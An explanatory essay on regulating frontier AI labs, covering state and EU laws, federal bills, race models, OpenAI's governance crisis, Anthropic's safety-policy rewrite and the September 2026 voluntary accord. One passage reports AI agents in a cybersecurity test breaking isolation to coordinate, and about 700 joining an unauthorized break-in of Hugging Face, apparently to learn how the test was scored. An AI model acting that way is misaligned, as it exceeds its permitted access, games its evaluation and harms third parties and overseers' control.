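# Whether AI labs should be regulated as an industry, and what the rules would need to cover

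## AI labs and the rules that bind them today

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. American statutes call these companies frontier developers and their most advanced models frontier models, and usually define the models by the amount of computation used to train them. Since 2023 lawmakers have considered whether to regulate the labs as an industry, with binding rules and a regulator of their own, as they regulate airlines, banks and drug makers. By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws that impose duties on these developers, but the US Congress had not.

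### What a lab does, and where a rule can take hold

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the weights, the lab runs an enormous body of text and other data through the network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting them until the network predicts well what comes next. It then trains the network further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. The result is a file that costs far less to run than to make, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out, so a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it.

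Testing overlaps with the later stages of training. Staff, sometimes with outside experts, check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guide a novice towards a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. These tests cannot rule out every danger, because a general-purpose model might perform too many tasks to try them all. Anderljung and colleagues add that some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, though other researchers dispute this. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, by connecting it to tools or asking it to reason step by step.

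Labs often have their own staff use a new model to write code and help with research before any release. This is called internal deployment, and it does not always lead to a release. When a lab does release a model, it may keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access over the internet, which lets it withdraw the model later. It may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw the model.

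A government can regulate at any of these points. It can require a developer to register before a large training run, or to guard the weights during the run. It can require particular tests, or require that outsiders conduct them. At release it can require a published report, as the three state laws do, or it can forbid release until a regulator approves, which is called licensing. After release it can make the developer report accidents and test again when new abilities are discovered.

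What a law covers depends heavily on the stage of a model's life at which it applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A lab's own use of its model, however heavy, therefore does not count as deployment, and the drafters had to name internal use separately to cover it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should cover a model's whole life, partly because a model can be stolen before release and dangerous abilities can be discovered afterward.

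An incident in July 2026 gave that conclusion some support. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents, which are models that work on long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

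### Industry regulation, general law and self-governance

Industry regulation means binding rules written for one industry and enforced by a body with power over its firms. It usually includes a defined set of firms, a standard they must meet, inspections to check compliance, a regulator, and penalties. American civil aviation has all five. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified that the design meets published safety standards. The agency's inspectors visit factories and carriers, and it can fine a company or ground a fleet.

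General law also applies to AI labs. A lab that deceives its customers or carelessly injures somebody can end up in court like any other firm. Most of this law takes effect after the harm, though, and doesn't provide for inspections beforehand. Some of it can impose severe restrictions earlier, as when the federal government used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but nobody wrote those controls with AI labs in mind.

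Self-governance means following rules that a company or trade body sets for itself and can change or drop without legal penalty. AI labs govern themselves mainly through safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks the developer tests for, what results trigger safeguards and who decides. Twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Supervised self-regulation is an intermediate form in which an industry body writes and enforces the rules while a government agency keeps the power to approve, change or reject them.

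"No industry gets to police itself," said Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, when she and two colleagues published the outline of an AI safety bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her statement slightly overstates American law, since stockbrokers do something close to policing themselves under federal supervision. But it fairly described what was unusual about AI labs until quite recently, when they wrote the standard and judged their own compliance, and no statute penalized them for falling short.

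The new state laws change some of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, defines which firms it covers and places the heaviest duties on developers above both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. The act sets no safety standard of its own. Each large developer must write, publish and comply with its own framework. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer decides how much risk is too much. The developer may also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

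So New York law will require a lab to follow its own framework, but it might not stop the lab from writing a weak one. This is stricter than self-governance but much less strict than aviation regulation. The new office has rulemaking authority, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and may fill part of that gap.

The rules are also weak on inspection. New York's act relies mainly on what developers report about themselves. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a US state AI law. The auditor will check compliance with the statute, which requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, so much of the audit will measure the company against its own framework.

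All three state laws aim at catastrophic risk, a term with a narrow legal meaning. In Illinois and New York it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover lost jobs, copyright or the effect of chatbots on children. Other laws may deal with those issues, but they are not the main subject of the dispute over regulating frontier developers.

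### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its two dozen authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement. The paper argued that frontier models differ from ordinary software in three ways. Dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, copies were on public websites within about a week.

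If that is right, rules for particular uses of AI, in hospitals or power stations for example, will miss some of the worst cases, because the danger may come from a user whom no sector regulator supervises. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed three building blocks aimed at the developer:

- processes for setting safety standards and updating them as the technology changes;
- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are building;
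- mechanisms to make developers comply, which might mean a supervisory authority with the power to punish, or licences for releasing and perhaps even for training a frontier model.

They also sketched what a first set of standards might require: thorough risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and reassessment when new information emerges after release. They considered industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably not be enough.

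The paper was partly a forecast. It stated that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and it acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. It raised concerns about both overregulation and delay. A reader in 2023 could accept its whole argument and still think that legislation might wait.

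OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover generative models, and governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

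Federal policy turned against regulation in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration also renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remains the Commerce Department's body for AI testing and standards. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike it from the budget package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

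The states kept legislating regardless. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. The RAISE Act's own findings acknowledge that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, and justify the law on the ground that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information. The state laws are therefore weak evidence about what strict regulation would do, good or bad, and nobody has tried it on an AI lab for long enough to know.

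The federal debate over regulating AI labs resumed in 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic restricted its release in April. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order that would allow the public release of such models only after they had been "proven safe". The milder order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Later that summer, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress interprets this as government approval in practice.

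On 23 July Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) says the bill would set tiered duties, heavier for larger developers, and require independent audits. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for new language on keeping models contained after the Hugging Face break-in. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate, asking that the government take over setting safety standards from the companies (ARI, 2026). By then the labs themselves wanted legislation of some kind, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff,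 2026) welcomed the fact that the biggest of them were "clamoring for regulation". However, a company that asks for a published framework is asking for something very different from a licence.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Type of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | California | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
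| RAISE Act | New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with a state office | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Illinois | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted; most provisions start 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Union | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
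| FRONTIER Act | United States | Evaluation by independent verifiers and a power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Original bill July 2026, since revised; not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | United States | Licensing: approval before release | Announced in the Senate 3 December 2026; not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | United States | Government-set safety standards, with government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026; not enacted |

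The two newest federal texts are days old. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge them the strongest and most comprehensive so far, and rank the SAFE AI Act first. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess a developer's safety practices, while SAFE would have the government do it. Of the three, only SAFE currently has a sponsor from each party. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the original FRONTIER Act, now leads the revised version, which does not have Obernolte's name on it.

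The bills also differ from earlier federal efforts on preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which would probably have suspended much of what California, New York and Illinois had just enacted. None of the three current proposals would override a stronger state law. If one passes in its present form, a lab could need to comply with federal law and several state laws at once, as well as EU law for any model it offers in Europe.

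## The argument from competition and mission drift

The case for binding rules usually begins with a doubt about the labs' own promises. Nobody has to think the labs dishonest to share it. In outline the argument runs:

1. A frontier model could seriously harm people who neither built it nor bought it.
2. Precautions against such harm cost a lab time, staff and computing power.
3. A lab that pays these costs while its rivals do not will fall behind, so rivalry gives even a lab that wants to be careful a reason to hurry.
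4. A lab that lives on investment and revenue tends, over the years, to care less about caution. This is mission drift.
5. A lab's promises will therefore tend to weaken when they become expensive to keep.
6. So somebody outside the lab should set a minimum standard and penalise labs that fall below it.

Rivalry and mission drift are often mentioned together, but either could occur without the other. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes two people who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and whose complaints illustrate the difference. Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on keeping advanced AI under control, criticized what OpenAI had come to value, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". A safety researcher who left a few months later was concerned about competitors, because even if a lab truly wants to act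 responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up".

The difference between competitive pressure and mission drift matters to anyone drafting a law. A lab whose only problem is competitive pressure should welcome a rule that also binds its competitors, and might help write a good one, but a lab whose mission has drifted has reason to resist the rule or help write a weak one. Mission drift could also continue after competition ended, even if one lab drove all the others out of business.

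### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. The numbers below are illustrative and represent each lab's overall rating of the outcome, with Lab A's listed first.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Lab A fast** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by being careful and 3 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both go fast and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab could sincerely say it would prefer a careful industry and still race.

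Suppose a regulator penalizes any lab that goes fast. Against a careful rival, going fast then earns 8 minus the penalty, which is less than the 6 from being careful if the penalty exceeds 2. Against a fast rival, it earns 3 minus the penalty, which is less than the 2 from being careful if the penalty exceeds 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, so both labs earn 6 and incur no penalty. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each lab does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one goes fast while the other is careful and earns only 2.

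Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator detects a quarter of violations, the fine must exceed 8, since a quarter of 8 is 2. That is as much as a lab could make by winning the race outright. If the regulator detects half, a fine above 4 is enough, so better inspection can partly replace heavier fines.

The result changes if Lab B is outside the regulator's reach, perhaps because it is abroad or because the law's thresholds miss it. B faces no penalty and goes fast. A faces a penalty above 2 and stays careful, so A gets 2 and B gets 8. That is one point less for A and five more for B than in the unregulated race. The table doesn't show whether the public is safer, because it includes only what the labs care about. One careless lab may well be less dangerous than two. But if customers and researchers leave A,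 the careless lab may end up building the most capable model with no close competitor. The dispute over competition with China is largely about the case where one lab is outside the regulator's reach.

In the game, the labs also choose only once, whereas real labs release models every few months and watch one another closely. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast itself in every later round. A lab that breaks the pattern gets 8 once and 3 in each round after that, instead of 6 every round. Staying careful is the better choice if each round has more than a 40% chance of being followed by another. So rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator, provided that they can see a breach and do not think the next round will settle everything.

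### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a richer version of this game, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team hates to lose.

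When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. However, the team also faces slightly more danger in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the added danger balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because a team gains little by cutting safety when skill mostly decides the race.

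The table gives the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the authors. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams, so a leader is less careful when a rival is close behind.

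Adding teams can reduce the danger rather than increase it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The finding about information is the troublesome one for regulators, because disclosure is the main tool of the laws now in force. Requiring labs to publish how capable an unreleased AI model is might intensify the race. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not cover a duty to publish precautions, though they add that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. The percentages deserve little weight because the model assumes a single finish line, no sales along the way and no regulator.

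*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds sales and a chance of getting caught skipping precautions. Developers work towards a large prize over a series of rounds and earn something from sales in each one. A safe developer pays for its precautions. An unsafe one saves that cost and works *s* times as fast (*s* now means speed), but it runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains, and it earns nothing in any round in which it gets caught. Over time, developers copy whatever strategy earns more.

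In a short race the prize swamps everything else, and two thresholds separate the cases. If everyone is unsafe, everyone arrives *s* times as fast but keeps the gains only with probability 1 − *p*. The group therefore does better with safety when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, and because of that temptation safe conduct spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For developers who gain 50% in speed by cutting corners, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

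- Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that developers take care unprompted, and a rule changes little.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, all of them would do better if all were safe, yet they race. A rule helps.
- Below 0.33, racing pays better even for the group, and a rule only slows useful work.

Adding developers to the race raises the upper threshold, which widens the range in which a rule helps. In a long race, where steady income matters more than a distant prize, developers in the model can be too cautious, in which case a regulator would do better to encourage some risk.

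This is a serious argument against regulating by reflex, but it has a large gap because the model ignores harm to people outside the race. Its "social welfare" is the developers' average payoff, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the disaster among the competitors, and the result for short races held, but that version still left out everyone else. If their losses are counted, a rule starts to help at a lower risk, which might be much lower for a disaster that kills thousands. Nobody has measured *p* or *s* for a real lab, so the model is better for checking whether an argument is consistent than for choosing a policy.

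### OpenAI's charter and its board

Evidence for mission drift has to come from the histories of particular companies, and OpenAI's is the longest. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that OpenAI also foresaw the race problem in its charter. The charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

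The charter does not define which projects qualify or how close to success they must be, beyond suggesting a better-than-even chance within two years as a typical trigger. This makes it hard to show that OpenAI has broken the promise, or to say when OpenAI would have to keep it.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to attract capital, capped investors' returns, and kept the nonprofit's board in charge. Investors had no seat on the board, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and the directors' duty was to "humanity". On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Within days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the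 board.

A year after OpenAI's change of board, Caputo (2024) reported in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that almost half of the company's safety researchers had since left. By then OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion and planned to abolish the structure that had let the directors dismiss Altman. According to The Elysian, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined nonprofits and law firms in April 2025 in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI agreed to this the following month, after officials with legal power over charities had taken an interest. That October it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It kept the nonprofit control of the original design but replaced capped returns with ordinary shares.

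Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*). Anderson (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, quotes their description of OpenAI as an "experiment in self-governance". If any company could have put its mission ahead of its revenue, it should have been one whose board owed nothing to investors. Since that board failed, they concluded, governments have to step in.

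This is only one case, and Toner and McCauley were on the losing side of it. The board also explained itself so poorly that outsiders could not tell whether it was defending safety or mishandling a personnel dispute. But Toner and McCauley's point about structure does not depend on who was right about Altman. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and used it, but they had no hold over the engineers and investors, who could leave. Other labs have tried other designs, which ProMarket describes: Anthropic has a trust that will eventually appoint most of its directors, and DeepMind made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. A trust cannot stop staff or investors from leaving either. Stronger duties for directors might help somewhat.

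### Anthropic's withdrawn guarantee

Anthropic's record is better documented, because the company publishes each version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The commitment did not depend on what other labs did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

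Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had said that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach the highest level of security against theft of a model's weights.

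The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. It calls the difficulty a "collective action problem", which is the two-lab game by another name, and ties any promise to delay to the position of competitors. Two situations trigger one, and both concern models able to automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
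- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The policy does not promise a delay when a close rival is careless, although the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Premise 3 concerns this case, and a unilateral promise would be most valuable here. According to the same document, the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

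A company that never revised its safety policy would be ignoring evidence, and some of Anthropic's changes look more like learning than drift. It could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would turn out to be. Other changes are harder to classify. In May 2025, the same month it switched on a stricter tier of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop, reasoning that the threats in question did not warrant that protection. Some revisions have tightened the policy. Since April 2026, for example, the company's trust has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

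One way to distinguish rivalry from mission drift is by what prompted a change. The ambiguous tests concern AI itself, but the careless competitors are a market condition, and a lab with the same values it had in 2023 might respond to them in the same way. Anthropic's rewrite is therefore better evidence of rivalry than of mission drift. However, outsiders cannot observe motives, and a company that had drifted would offer the same explanation.

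Critics gave Anthropic credit for openness. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the rewrite as Anthropic giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it break them officially rather than silently. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also thought honesty was better than promises a company would not keep, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's motive may not matter much to somebody deciding whether to legislate, because the guarantee lapsed as models were becoming more capable and nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it.

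### Whether the market rewards caution

The argument also assumes that a careful lab loses ground, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly disputes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few did so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

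On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had started trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened. If investors punished every delay, the shares should have fallen. But one morning's price is weak evidence, and rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption might also have moved the shares.

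The pause refutes the crudest version of the race argument, that no lab can ever slow down alone, but it fits the more careful versions well. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a leader to spend some of its lead on safety, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In the two-lab game, too, each lab would gladly accept a rule that slowed both.

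Customers pay mainly for their own safety. A bank will switch suppliers to get a model that does not leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Insurers could provide some of the missing incentive by charging careless labs more, but a premium reflects only what the lab itself might have to pay. If a disaster cost more than the company was worth, the victims would bear the excess. Amodei himself does not think reputation is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and sets out principles for legislation in the same essay.

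### Agreements between rivals

Even if rivalry is as strong as it is in the game-theory models, it shows only that the labs need a way to bind one another, such as a contract to pause whenever an AI model fails a safety test. In the game, this contract would raise each lab's payoff from 3 to 6. It would need a penalty clause, because each lab could still gain 2 by cheating.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination between AI labs on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence. OpenAI's promise to stop competing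 with a safer project could raise the same problem once the two companies agreed on terms.

Many milder forms of cooperation would probably be lawful, but legal uncertainty still deters companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, possibly for this reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A federal statute treats joint research more leniently, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the statute to allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger. Congress could also copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats, and the agencies could issue new guidelines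 without waiting for Congress.

The law has reason to be suspicious when a few leading companies agree to slow down. They may be preventing a disaster or protecting their prices, and the agreement could look much the same in both cases, so someone without a stake would have to check. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes supervised self-regulation modeled on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' own regulatory body. Each lab would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by a government agency, and the body could require experts to attack a model's safeguards before release.

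Such a body would supply the missing penalty without making the state the day-to-day regulator, but the state would still have to require labs to join, as federal law requires nearly all stockbrokers to belong to FINRA. If membership were optional, a lab that stayed out would be in Lab B's position, free to go fast while the members held back.

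## Whether the companies can govern themselves

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, but the US government has not yet compelled any lab to join an industry body. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump as seeing "tremendous self-policing" in the industry. The case for self-governance has better support than Trump's impression, including some from opponents of self-governance.

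### The case for leaving it to the labs

Most people who can tell whether a test result signals danger work for the company that ran the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to set safety standards, but accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the labs have the deep technical expertise. A legislature without that expertise can easily write the wrong rule. If a 2023 statute had required the quick tests of biological knowledge that Anthropic later found inconclusive, every lab might still have to run them.

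A company can also change its rules quickly. Anthropic updated its safety policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, whereas New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year and a half after the legislature passed it. Congress is slower still. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed an earlier House AI task force's proposals as "rendered obsolete", partly because the technology had moved on.

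The labs have already taken some steps to govern themselves. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before the first American statute requiring one took effect. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Its aims, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, include safety research, best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and the rest of the industry. A lab that discovers a new way round its safeguards can warn its rivals through such a body much sooner than a regulator could write a rule about it.

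The labs have also held back models when no statute required it. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026 and postponed a training run in November. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Defenders of self-governance can also argue that a lab has strong reasons to avoid accidents, since a model that breaks into other companies' computers is a defective product as well as a public danger. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, sees "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

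All of this can be true even if the present arrangements are unfinished. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves questions open.

The labs' expertise is a good reason to consult them when writing rules, but a poor reason to let them judge their own compliance, and ARI makes the same distinction. A company that can tighten a rule in weeks can also loosen it in weeks, as Anthropic did with its guarantee in February. The examples of restraint are the strongest part of the case for self-governance, though it is hard to know how much they prove. OpenAI halted its rollout the day before a White House meeting on AI, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and while Congress was considering legislation.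 A company may show less restraint once legislators lose interest.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it, according to press accounts summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with Johnson at a state dinner, and Huang helped gather support. Trump signed it with Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed.

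The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. It had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

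| What each company promised | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they do what their developers intend, during training and deployment | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
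| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". That last phrase is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. The companies also faced an anxious public. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

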